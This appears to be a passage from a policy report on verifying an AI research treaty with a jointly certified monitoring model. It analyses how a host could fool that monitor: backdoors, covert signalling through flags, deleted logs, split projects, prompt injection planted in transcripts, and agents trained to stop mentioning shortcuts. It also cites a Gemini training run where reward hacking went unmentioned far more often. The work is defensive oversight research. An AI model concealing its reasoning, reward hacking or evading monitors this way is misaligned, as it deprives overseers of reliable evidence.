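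Joint training would come closest to the nuclear approach and give both sides the best view of the data, code and random numbers. The main obstacle is secrecy. Building a model that can recognize new training methods takes good training methods, and neither side would want to show its best ones to the other. They could use only published methods, but the resulting model might miss more violations.

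The jointly trained model might itself violate the treaty. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit programming code to 5% of a model's training data and cap its score on tests of AI research skill, to stop AI systems from automating restricted research. An agreed model has to understand research code well, so the treaty would probably need to exempt it and guard its weights. A capable open-weight model would pose the same risk, and its weights couldn't be guarded because they are already public.

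A developer in a third country would have less reason to favor either rival, and neither rival would need to reveal its own methods. But it might be hard to find a developer that is both capable and independent. One that relied on American chips or Chinese customers would be open to pressure from the American or Chinese government, and either side's intelligence service could try to secretly poison its training data.

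An international body could build its own model or adapt an existing one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated, which would help when the model flagged a violation by a powerful state. They identify staffing as the main objection. Inspectors at the IAEA and the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If the international body couldn't hire enough of these engineers, it would have to license a model from a company and depend on that company's honesty.

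The remaining option is to use two models, one from each side. Both would read the same transcripts, so neither government would have to trust the other's model to catch violations. But the host would have to let a model chosen by its rival read everything.

### What a second model adds

Suppose two models each miss 10% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of permitted runs, and a run is flagged if either model flags it. If their errors are independent, both models miss a given violation 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and the false-alarm rate nearly doubles to 1.99% (1 − 0.99²). The table applies these rates to the earlier example of a million transcripts with 100 violations.

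| Arrangement | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 10 | 9,999 |
| Two models, independent errors, either can flag | 1 | 19,898 |
| Two models, identical errors, either can flag | 10 | 9,999 |
| Two models, independent errors, both must flag | 19 | 100 |

A second model adds nothing if it makes the same errors as the first. Real models' errors would probably overlap only in part. If the first model missed ten violations and the second missed half of those, five would escape both. Models from different countries may still learn from much of the same public text and misapply the same vague rule, and a transcript written to look harmless might fool both.

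Certifiers could measure the overlap by testing both models on the same invented violations. If each model missed ten out of 100 and their errors were independent, about one violation would get past both. If six got past both, the second model would catch only four of the ten violations the first missed, rather than about nine.

If either model can raise a flag, the verifier is protected even when the host has put a backdoor in its own model, because the verifier's model can still catch the violation. Requiring both to agree would cut false alarms to 100, but it would let the host's model block every finding. Under the first rule, however, a verifier could tune its model to flag harmless runs and use the flags as an excuse to demand more access. A compromise would be to investigate when both models flag a run and mark it "needs review" when only one does, with a limit on what the verifier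 could see during the review.

The verifier's model could also leak secrets through which runs it flags. One yes-or-no flag on each of a million transcripts can carry up to a million bits. Flagging half of them would look suspicious, but flagging only 1% could still carry about 80,000 bits, enough for roughly 650 of the 24-character passwords. Blocking free text wouldn't stop this, so the host would have to inspect its rival's model for backdoors as carefully as the verifier inspected the host's. Having two models would therefore reduce the need for trust but not remove it.

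### When the certificate runs out

Certification would have to be repeated far more often than in older treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the inspection rules of the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention still largely work because chemical weapons haven't fundamentally changed. AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. An agreed model certified in January might not recognize a training method invented in June, and by then someone might have found a reliable way to fool it.

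*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each conclusion in an audit of an AI company should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. It recommends periodic in-depth audits, reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest. For an agreed model, the assumptions would include the weights, the instructions, the list of permitted labels, the software that blocks other output, and the type of chip. A change to any of these could affect the results. New instructions, for example, should trigger new tests, because prompt changes made such a difference to the medical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied.

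Even a small update to the weights would need a full check for backdoors, because a saboteur could use it to plant one. The two sides could also run the old and new versions on the same transcripts for a few weeks and send any differences in output to review. This would show whether the new version had become less accurate on ordinary work, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor whose trigger nobody had used yet.

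If both sides had to approve each update, a host that knew how to fool the current model could keep refusing a better version. A verifier that reported a weakness to get it fixed would also be telling the host how to exploit it. The treaty could set an expiry date for the model's certificate and require closer human inspection if the parties hadn't approved a replacement by then. That would discourage the host from stalling, but a verifier that wanted its own people inside the data center might then stall instead. A neutral panel that could extend the certificate for a short period would weaken both incentives.

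### Who pays the certifier and who checks its work

If the treaty relied on outside experts to certify the model, both governments would worry about who influenced those experts. Financial auditors have a conflict of interest because the companies they examine pay them. Similarly, a certifier paid by the host might tolerate a model that misses violations, and one paid by the verifier might tolerate a model that leaks sensitive information.

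Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favorable auditor. They call for cooling-off periods when people move between auditing and the AI industry, and for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. In a treaty, the parties could pay fixed contributions into a common fund and choose the certifier by lot from a list that both had approved. They would need to settle this early. By 2001, five years into the Trilateral Initiative, its members favored broadly shared funding, but Shea reported that the states had made no specific commitments.

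Cooling-off periods would worsen the staffing problem. Engineers would have good reason to refuse a certification job that came with a large pay cut and kept them from returning to an AI company for a year or two afterward. The fund might have to pay salaries close to those in industry, including during the cooling-off period.

Someone would also have to check the certifier's work. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. No government stands above two rival states, so a treaty would need a joint commission instead, with equal numbers from each side and perhaps a neutral chair. The commission could test certifiers by planting backdoors in models and counting how many the certifiers found.

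Current auditing methods fall well short of what a treaty would require. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and place the best existing practice at the first. Auditors could rule out significant deception by a company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible. Their proposal concerns companies, whereas a treaty certifier might have to detect deception by a government with its own intelligence service.

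## Proving that the certified model produced the report

Certification settles which model should read the transcripts, but the filter runs in the host's building, and the verifier sees only its reports. In the pipeline case, the agreed model might correctly label the run "restricted", and the host could change the label to "permitted" before sending the report. The host could also run a different model, or add a line to the instructions saying that efficiency tests count as maintenance. In each case the verifier would receive the same one-word report and couldn't tell that anything was wrong.

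### What a proof has to pin down

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on proving what a language model computed, writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where W is the weights, x is the text the model reads, r is the random seed that settles choices between likely words, and y is the output. Under a treaty, x would combine the agreed instructions with the host's transcript, so the proof would have to cover five things: the weights, the instructions, the transcript, the seed and the output. A host that could change any one of them could cheat.

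| Item | What the host could do if it were free to change | How to pin it down |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run a model trained to clear everything | Fingerprint of the certified file |
| Instructions | Tell the model to treat efficiency tests as maintenance | Fingerprint of the agreed text |
| Input | Give the model a transcript without the 40 incriminating entries | Hash commitment sent when the logging software writes the entry |
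| Settings | Repeat the run until the label is "permitted" | An agreed seed, or no randomness |
| Output | Replace "restricted" with "permitted" | Include the label in whatever the chip signs or the proof covers |

The fingerprints are hashes, which change completely if even one character of the file changes. Solberg requires the settings to include a seed that the model's operator did not choose. The parties could avoid seeds by having the model always pick the most likely word.

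### Hardware attestation

The cheapest method relies on a chip that can vouch for what it ran:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a matching public key.
2. When the filter starts, the chip computes fingerprints of the software, weights and instructions.
3. The model reads the transcript and produces a label.
4. The chip signs a statement containing all the fingerprints, including the transcript's, and the label.
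5. The verifier checks the signature with the public key and compares the fingerprints with the certified ones.

Signing takes almost no computing, so the chip could do this for every report. The trusted execution environment in Duddu and He's prototype works this way.

According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the verifier has to trust the chip manufacturer's master keys, its firmware (the chip's built-in software), and the chip's resistance to attackers who deduce secrets from signs such as power use. Anyone who extracts a signing key can put a valid signature on a false statement. A host would have the chips in its own building and could practise extracting keys from identical ones elsewhere.

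In a treaty between the United States and China, the chip's manufacturer would be as hard to trust as its host. If the filter ran on Nvidia chips in an American data center, Chinese inspectors would have to believe that the US government had never obtained Nvidia's keys. American inspectors would have the same doubt about Chinese chips in China. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, Cankaya considers it unlikely that rival states would trust commercial vendors to hold out against foreign governments, "let alone their own". Under the draft's rule, each party should distrust any chip it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it, so no single chip's signature could satisfy both sides.

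Attestation might still catch a company that cheated without its government's help, because most companies probably couldn't forge a signature. To catch a cheating government, the verifier needs a method that doesn't require trusting the host's chips.

### Running the model again

One method is recomputation, which means running the same model on the same input again on other hardware. The host first commits to the fingerprint of every transcript and report. The verifier then picks some of them at random, so the host can't limit its honest work to the reports that will be checked. The agreed model reads the chosen transcripts again, and software compares the new labels with the originals.

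The second reading exposes the same secrets as the first, so it has to happen somewhere the host controls. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the monitored facility, even in encrypted form. Each side supplies computers that it trusts, and the two sides cross-check the results. Both sides have to trust the room, though not each other's chips, as with the trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues suggest.

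Comparing the two results is hard because AI chips round their numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a chip that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and still gets 100 after adding another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A real chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in groups that depend on the hardware, the software and how many requests it is handling at once. Most of the resulting differences are harmless, but one can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and every later word may then change too.

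Auditors have usually dealt with this by accepting approximate matches. An approximate match can hide deliberate changes. MIRI gives secret messages as an example in its *Summary* (2026) of the research. Suppose a 150-word summary contains ten places where two words are nearly tied and the auditor accepts either. Someone who had tampered with the software could encode ten bits in those choices, so 13 summaries would be enough to smuggle out the 24-character password from the earlier example. A host could also use this tolerance to turn a borderline "needs review" into "permitted" and blame the change on rounding.

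*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that this tolerance is mostly unnecessary. The differences disappear once the operator records five details: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests processed together at each step. The first four rarely change, and the fifth requires recording one whole number per step. With these held constant, repeated runs of unmodified standard software gave results identical to the last bit, even on different chips of the same type. The only real randomness came from software that ran certain compressed models and added partial sums in whatever order they arrived. Switching to another routine removed it.

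Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. In a test on part of a small Qwen model, with a text of 4,000 tokens, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. Under a treaty, China could use such a program to check work done on American chips with processors made in China. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most leading models are of this type. Cankaya expects that covering them will require no new kinds of arithmetic. Cankaya has not tested chips from other manufacturers.

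The list of details may also need to be longer. In *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From*, Ronan (2026) traced differences between supposedly repeatable model runs on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to the order of requests, stored compiled code, the device and the state of the server. The parties would need to test their list on the exact equipment they planned to use.

They could also choose software that gives the same result however the server groups its work. *Vosti* (2026) describes such a system, which passed all 5,488 bit-for-bit comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. But Cankaya points out that with this type of software in general, the output no longer shows how many requests the chips were handling. With ordinary software, a host that secretly ran extra jobs alongside the filter would change the rounding and fail the comparison.

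Even with an exact comparison, the parties can't tell from a mismatch alone what caused it. Cankaya notes that it could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in memory. The agreement would soon collapse if the parties treated every mismatch as a violation, but nobody would fear getting caught if they were all excused as faults. Repeating the computation would rule out an error in the check, but the parties would still need an agreed procedure for deciding who was to blame.

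### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof lets the verifier check a computation without repeating it or trusting any chip in the host's building. This works because checking an answer can take far less computation than finding it. Suppose a host says that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. The verifier picks a random column of numbers, r, and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. For tables with 4,000 rows and columns, the test takes 48 million multiplications instead of 64 billion, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail it. Running a language model consists largely of such multiplications. The verifier here still sees all the numbers, but more advanced proofs can hide them.

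Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves a reply came from a particular model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with AI pacing rules. In outline, FlashProve works as follows:

1. Engineers convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, because a proof needs exact values.
2. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, this takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.
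3. After the model has answered, the proving software goes through the text again and records the intermediate values of the computation.
4. It encodes the record with an error-correcting code, which spreads every value over many positions. A single false value would therefore alter much of the encoded record.
5. It commits to the encoded record and reveals masked values at positions the operator can't choose. These are enough to check that the steps fit together and used the committed weights.
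6. The verifier checks the proof on an ordinary processor, without the weights.

The verifier has to trust the mathematics, including the security of the hash functions, and the program that checks the proof. Anthropic's team proved the main guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. But *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the team won't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Rival states could reduce this risk if each wrote its own checking program.

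FlashProve is far faster than earlier systems. Anthropic tested it on a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. On one H100 chip, FlashProve proved about 110 tokens a second when it handled requests in batches. Proving 1,000 tokens from this model had previously taken 14.3 hours, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). A FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.

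FlashProve does not yet offer several things a treaty filter would need. Solberg notes that it covers at most 1,024 tokens at a time and by default proves only the last token, checking that this token was the model's most likely choice. One token could be enough for a compliance label, so the default suits a treaty filter better than a chatbot. The length limit is a much bigger obstacle. The pipeline transcript has about 60,000 words, or 80,000 tokens, and would fill nearly 80 windows. The agreed model could label each window separately, but it would often miss violations whose evidence was spread over several windows. Solberg's own system, Sable, has produced proofs for texts of up to 16,384 tokens, about a fifth of that transcript.

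Another problem with FlashProve is that it hides the weights from a user who already knows the prompt, whereas in a treaty both sides would have the weights and the transcript would be the secret. The proof would have to hide the transcript and show only that it matched the host's earlier commitment. Sable is even less suitable, because its proofs reveal some information about the computation to whoever checks them. Song's design does aim to hide prompts, and it saves effort by proving only random samples of the computation behind each reply. However, with its default settings, an operator could replace almost half the words in a reply and still pass. The design is mainly meant to catch operators who save money by running a cheaper model, whereas a treaty host might need to change only one word.

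Converting the model to whole numbers would be less of a problem for a treaty than for a commercial service. A company's proofs would apply to a slightly different model from the one its customers use, but treaty parties could certify the whole-number version and run that. They would have to repeat the accuracy tests on it, because the conversion changes the model's behavior. In Solberg's test, the converted model and the original agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions.

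### Checking every report or one in a hundred

Anthropic says FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Pogorelec reports that the measurements behind this range were about 72 times across runs and 94 times at the heaviest load, compared with standard software on eight H100s.

Suppose the agreed model has to read a million transcripts as long as the one in the pipeline case, or 80 billion tokens. At 110 tokens a second, proving all of them would take about 200,000 H100-hours. Reading them without proofs would take 2,100 to 2,800 H100-hours (200,000 divided by 94 and by 72).

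| Method | Every transcript | A random 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation on the same type of chip | 2,100 to 2,800 H100-hours | 21 to 28 H100-hours |
| Cryptographic proof | about 200,000 H100-hours | about 2,000 H100-hours |

A laboratory of 1,000 researchers might produce a million transcripts in three weeks, so proving all of them would keep about 400 H100s busy. That is 0.04% of the chips at a company with a million. This rough estimate assumes that FlashProve could split long transcripts into windows without extra computation. A more capable agreed model would probably use more parameters per token, and longer windows would also increase the computation per token. Even if proofs required ten times as much computation, they would occupy only 4,000 chips, or 0.4% of the company's total.

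Checking a sample is much cheaper, but it works well only against frequent cheating. If a share *p* of the reports is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false report is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a host that falsified 0.1% of its records. Checking 1% of a million reports, or 10,000, would almost certainly expose a host that had falsified 1,000 of them. The chance would be 63% if the host had falsified 100 reports, and 1% if it had falsified only the report on the pipeline run.

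Cankaya argues for sampling on the grounds that a state hiding its cheating has to succeed every time. That makes sense for a large research program, which would leave hundreds of incriminating transcripts, but it is much less convincing for a single experiment that yields a 30% saving in every later training run. A host might well accept a 1% risk of detection for that saving.

Recomputing every transcript would take about as much computation as proving 1% of them. Each side would run the filter on its own computers, and they would release a label only if the results matched. If both sides can accept the verifier's computers in the host's building, recomputation looks like the better choice for now. Proofs would be more attractive where the host refused to admit foreign hardware, for instance at a military site. The better choice may also change quickly. In a draft, Cankaya made recomputation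 the first choice and proofs the fallback, but in a later update admitted to having underestimated how soon proofs would be practical.

### Valid proofs of wrong labels

All three methods would accept a false report if the host had falsified the transcript before committing to it. If the host deleted entries 281 to 320 of the pipeline transcript as the agent wrote them, the agreed model would read the remaining 560 entries, all maintenance, and label the run "permitted". The chip would sign that label, a second computer would reproduce it exactly, and FlashProve's successor could prove that the model produced it. Song likewise says that a proof does not cover whether outside tools' results are true, so an agent's false record of a job on rented chips would also pass. Capturing data at the network boundary, as Cankaya proposes, would make such edits harder to hide.

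The methods would also confirm a report that contains the agreed model's ordinary mistakes. METR's best readers missed 13% of the reward hacking in its test, and recomputing their readings exactly would reproduce those misses. A backdoor in the certified weights would also pass every check, because the host would have run the model that both sides approved.

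## How a host could shape what the model reads

A host could cheat without tampering with the agreed model or its reports, by controlling what goes into the transcripts. The table lists five ways to do this, how each might look in the pipeline case, and the main defence against it.

| Opportunity | In the pipeline case | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Leave transcripts out | The company deletes the 40 entries about the new training method. | Copy the traffic before the host can edit it |
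| Use misleading names | The agent's experiment appears in the log as a "filter test". | Compare the log with measured chip use |
| Spread one project over many runs | One agent works out the method, two others each train a model, and a fourth compares the results. | Let the agreed model read the whole project |
| Add text meant to sway the reader | A comment in the test code claims that inspectors have already approved it. | Treat transcript text only as evidence |
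| Train agents to write less revealing records | The agent runs the same test, but its reasoning never mentions a new method. | Ban training on the wording of transcripts |

Some of these practices also happen innocently. Companies divide work among agents for speed, and engineers choose uninformative names, such as "test 212" in the first invented transcript. A verifier who found a vague name or a divided project would need more evidence before accusing the host.

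### Copying the traffic before the host can edit it

If the host keeps the only log, it can delete an entry before anyone else knows that the entry exists. Cankaya proposes to prevent this with network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable:

1. The verifier installs a tap on each cable that connects a group of AI servers to the outside.
2. The tap computes a hash of each batch of traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes.
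3. The host keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest, which lists the file or conversation that each series of hashes belongs to.
4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes, and the host has to supply the matching traffic to a sealed computer room on its own premises.
5. If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the host has failed the check.

In the pipeline case, the agent's model might run on one group of servers and its tools on another. Each tool call and result would then pass through a network tap moments after it was produced. If the company later deleted entries 281 to 320, the verifier would still hold their hashes, and the company would have no data to match them. The agent's private reasoning might never leave the model's servers, but rerunning the model on the recorded inputs could reproduce it.

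Similar equipment is already in wide use. Cankaya notes that Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to record traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt, and that about 100 American service providers have probes for lawful wiretaps. But these operators want their recordings to work, while a treaty tap would need to resist a government that controls the building. Cankaya lists secure installation and power supply among the unsolved problems. Cankaya's target is for the whole verification system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but this is not an estimate based on a working system.

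Taps would also miss traffic that stays inside a group of servers. Cankaya's groups could contain a few hundred chips each, so the agent's 16-chip experiment would fit easily inside one. If the model and its tools ran there too, most of the transcript would never cross a tap. The verifier could require hosts to keep tools on separate servers, or place taps on the connections inside each group, but those carry far more data and would be more expensive to monitor.

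A host might also send data around the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such leaks below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, smuggling out a trillion eight-bit weights would take about 250 years, but sending the 60,000-word pipeline transcript as plain text would take less than an hour. A limit that protects a model's weights could therefore still allow a hidden exchange with a research agent, if the host could get the equipment past the guards.

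### Comparing names with chip use

The manifest is the host's description of its own work, so a company could record all the traffic honestly and still describe the agent's experiment as a filter test. One check is to compare the description with what the chips did. According to MIRI, Rahman and Tajdari developed a classifier that recognizes AI training from hardware measurements such as power consumption and memory use, without reading the data on the chips. They also describe a way to build classifiers for disguised training. If the "filter test" had the power and memory pattern of a training job, the agreed model would have good reason to look at the code.

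Measurements can also expose missing transcripts. Suppose a group of chips can generate 50 million tokens a day, but one day's transcripts contain only 30 million. The host would have to account for the other 40% of the chips' capacity. The chips might have been idle, so the verifier would also need power readings. Cankaya describes a more direct check. The verifier fills a computer's free memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it, so a hidden program would have no room to run. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes and filling their disks would take hours, so the host would lose some computing time.

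The comparison has to cover single jobs or small groups of chips, because a company-wide total would hide the experiment. At a company with a million chips, a 0.1% error over two weeks would be enough to hide 7,000 experiments of 48 chip-hours each. In a group of 256 chips, one such experiment would take up about 0.8% of a day's computing, which a good meter might detect.

Even a perfect meter can't show whether a training method is new. Scher points out that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be hard to enforce by classifying chip activity alone. The company in the pipeline case may retrain its support model every week, so it could call the experiment "weekly retraining" and the measurements would be consistent with that label. To tell the difference, the agreed model would have to compare the code with the method the company used before the agreement.

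Scher also suggests that organizations register their research plans in advance. If an experiment then turned out to be restricted, either the reviewers had misjudged the plan or the organization had bypassed registration, and bypassing it would be hard to excuse. Automating the review could reduce the delay it causes. But the employee in the pipeline case asked only for a faster pipeline, and the agent thought of the experiment while working on it. Registration would help only if agents had to stop and file a new plan before every training job, including routine ones.

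### Reading a whole project

If a host divided the pipeline experiment among four agents, the agreed model would find little in any one transcript. The first agent would discuss a method without testing it, and the two that trained models might not be told that the models would be compared. The fourth would receive two sets of results with no description of the methods. If the agreed model read each transcript separately, it could reasonably label at least three of them "permitted".

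The agreed model could avoid this by reading all the transcripts from a project together. The host shouldn't decide which transcripts belong together, since it could assign the four agents to four different projects. Software could instead link runs that opened the same files, used the same code or started each other's jobs. The linking has to happen before the model reads the transcripts, because a million transcripts form about 500 billion pairs, too many for the model to compare.

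Reading whole projects would be slow and would create a new security risk. A project with 500 transcripts as long as the pipeline agent's would contain 40 million tokens. The agreed model would probably have to make notes on each run and then read the notes, which, like any summary, could omit important facts. The notes would have to stay in the sealed environment until the project ended, perhaps for months. That would weaken the condition, proposed by Shumailov and colleagues, that the model retain nothing between jobs. The notes would also be a valuable target for spies because they would collect the most important parts of the host's research.

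Old transcripts may also become more informative as a project develops. The first agent's discussion might look harmless until the fourth agent's comparison appears a month later. Cankaya argues that verifiers could screen the original records again with newer software, because the hashes commit the host to those records. A host that divided a project would then have to get its transcripts past future models as well as the current one. Rescreening would also require the host to store the records for years, including customers' private text, and some of its contracts may forbid that.

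The links can still break when people carry ideas between projects. A researcher could read the first agent's proposal and describe it from memory to an agent at another company, leaving no shared file or account for software to find. A government that directed several companies could deliberately divide the work this way. The agreed model could look for similar experiments across all of a country's companies, but competing companies would then have to accept one system that held notes on all their secrets.

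### Text written for the agreed model

A language model receives both its instructions and the transcripts as text, so it may follow a sentence in a transcript as if the treaty parties had written it. This problem is known as prompt injection. People have already tried it on AI reviewers of research papers. Nikkei Asia reported in 2025 that it had found hidden instructions, such as to give only positive reviews, in 17 papers.

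Software couldn't delete every instruction from a transcript, because many are important evidence. The employee's request, the agent's orders to other agents and the manuals it consults all consist largely of instructions. Text may also persuade without giving an order. For example, the agreed model might accept as true the false comment that inspectors have already approved the test, and clear the run.

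The agreed model should treat everything in a transcript as evidence of what happened and take instructions only from the text that both sides approved. Developers can train a model to distinguish evidence from instructions, and certifiers can test it on invented transcripts that contain misleading comments. The model should also check claims against outside records. If a comment says the treaty body approved a test but the body has no record of doing so, the model should give that claim no weight. It could also read a transcript twice, once with a suspicious comment and once without it. If the comment had no bearing on the experiment but removing it changed the label, the run should go to review.

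Limiting the model's output would reduce the damage from a successful attempt to mislead it. Cankaya cites a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Someone who misled this auditor could not make it quote the files, but could still obtain a wrong answer, which is all a cheating host needs. Cankaya lists resistance to prompt injection as an open problem for AI inspectors, though the aim is a sufficient chance of detection with few false alarms, not perfection.

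The extra readings would take computing time, and the precautions would make the model somewhat more likely to treat honest comments as suspicious. The larger difficulty is that the host can practise on its own copy of the model and submit only text that worked. A second model that the host couldn't practise on would make submitting such text riskier for the host. The network taps would also add risk, because the host would have to preserve its attempt in the record, where a better model might find it later.

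Text addressed to an inspector is also harder to explain as a mistake than a missing log entry. But the host may not have written it. Agents read web pages and customers' documents, and anyone could plant such text there, including an intelligence service that wanted to incriminate the host. The agreed model should report where the text came from before anyone draws conclusions about intent.

### Agents that stop mentioning what they do

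A host can make transcripts less informative without editing them, by changing how its agents write. The best evidence comes from an accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts, as in METR's tests) also affected a model's written reasoning.

The accident matters because of how companies train agents. An agent attempts many tasks, a scorer rates each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Suppose the scorer reads the agent's reasoning and lowers the score whenever the agent discusses a shortcut. Training then rewards the agent both for giving up the shortcut and for taking it without saying so.

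Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of its solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459. In a comparable run after Google had removed the scorer's access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

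The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, and the shortcuts weren't restricted research, so the percentages don't predict how much a treaty host's agents would leave out. But the run shows that ordinary training can make a transcript less honest even when nobody intends it.

A host could easily repeat this mistake while trying to comply with the agreement. The obvious way to train its agents to avoid restricted research would be to have an AI judge read their transcripts and penalize violations. This might work for some agents, but others might keep doing the research and stop mentioning it. Companies already use similar methods for other kinds of bad behavior. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes using an AI judge to lower the reward for training runs that show undesirable behavior, such as deception. If such a judge reads the agent's reasoning, it can create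 the same pressure as Google's penalty.

Training on an agent's reasoning is tempting because it can help. The OpenAI paper *CoT Monitoring* reported that an AI monitor could detect reward hacking far better when it read an agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. Adding the monitor to training made agents more capable and better behaved, at least when the researchers applied only a little optimization pressure. A company that saw these early results might reasonably continue the training.

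Other ordinary engineering decisions can remove useful text. Reasoning costs money, and BottleCap AI's *ThinkingCap* (2026) reports training a Google model to write 39% less of it on average, with almost no loss of accuracy. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, a post on LessWrong, mentions a UK AI Security Institute finding that a KL penalty made a model's reasoning unfaithful. A KL penalty is a common training setting that discourages a model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. Work done that way may leave no text for an inspector to read.

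The most direct defence is a rule that hosts may score an agent's results but not the wording of its reasoning. Google already avoids penalizing what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why. Verifiers could enforce the rule by having the agreed model review the training code, including what the scorer receives as input. The host would lose a method that can improve its agents and would need another way to stop them from repeating customers' private details in their reasoning.

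The rule wouldn't cover models trained before the agreement, penalties on length, or designs that do more of their reasoning without words. Cankaya gives an example of a broader treaty rule that would require developers to keep their models' reasoning "monitorable". Reasoning is monitorable if the model can't do its tasks without writing it out and if it accurately reflects the model's goals and actions. This rule would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would need to find out what the model was doing without relying on what it wrote.

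Verifiers could use Google's measurement for this purpose. They could give each new version of a host's agent a fixed set of tasks that encourage shortcuts, identify the shortcuts from its code, and calculate the share it failed to mention. A rise from 11% to 36% would be a reason to inspect the training. The test would be less reliable if the agent recognized it and wrote more openly than usual.

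The effect on detection depends on what other evidence the agent leaves. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. The pipeline agent also left test code and a training job. If it had only designed the method and let someone else test it, the agreed model would have had much less evidence to examine.

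### Chips that the host never declared

All these defences apply only to data centers the verifier knows about. In the pipeline case, the employee could take the agent's idea to a small set of chips in an undeclared building and run the comparison there. Neither the taps nor the chip measurements would record the experiment, and the agreed model would have no transcript to read.

Eight H100s would be enough for many useful experiments, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Finding the people involved is easier while AI research depends on a small number of experts, whom inspectors can interview and intelligence agencies can watch. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a hidden project needs little besides chips and a capable model.

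Developers could also train large models at hidden sites, but at much greater expense. According to MIRI, Rahman calculated that someone could exceed 10²⁶ operations, the highest threshold in current AI regulation, with less than $4 billion of hardware divided into groups too small to trigger monitoring. MIRI considers this cost unappealing but not prohibitive for those determined to build advanced AI. It suggests keeping track of chips, limiting unregistered hardware and setting up whistleblower programs. Scher likewise expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects.

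Monitoring the declared chips would still make a hidden discovery less useful. Scher cites research showing that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the amount of computing used. A host would therefore want to test and use its method on its largest clusters, which the verifier would probably be monitoring. In the pipeline case, a review of the training code would catch the company unless it kept the method off its monitored chips, losing the 30% saving on most of its computing.

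## How verifiers can audit what was left out

If the verifier never learns about the pipeline agent's experiment, the logging software may have failed to record the 40 entries. The agreed model may also have read them and labelled the run "permitted", or it may have flagged the run but the flag disappeared before the report left the building. From outside, the verifier can't tell which of these happened, but each needs a different audit.

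| Omission | Where it arises | Audits that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in capture | Part of the agent's work never enters the transcript | Comparison with chip measurements, network records and other transcripts |
| Miss | The agreed model labels a violation "permitted" | Rereading a sample of permitted transcripts, planting violations, or running a second model |
| Dropped flag | The model flags a violation, but the flag never reaches the verifier | Matching labels to transcripts, or recomputation |

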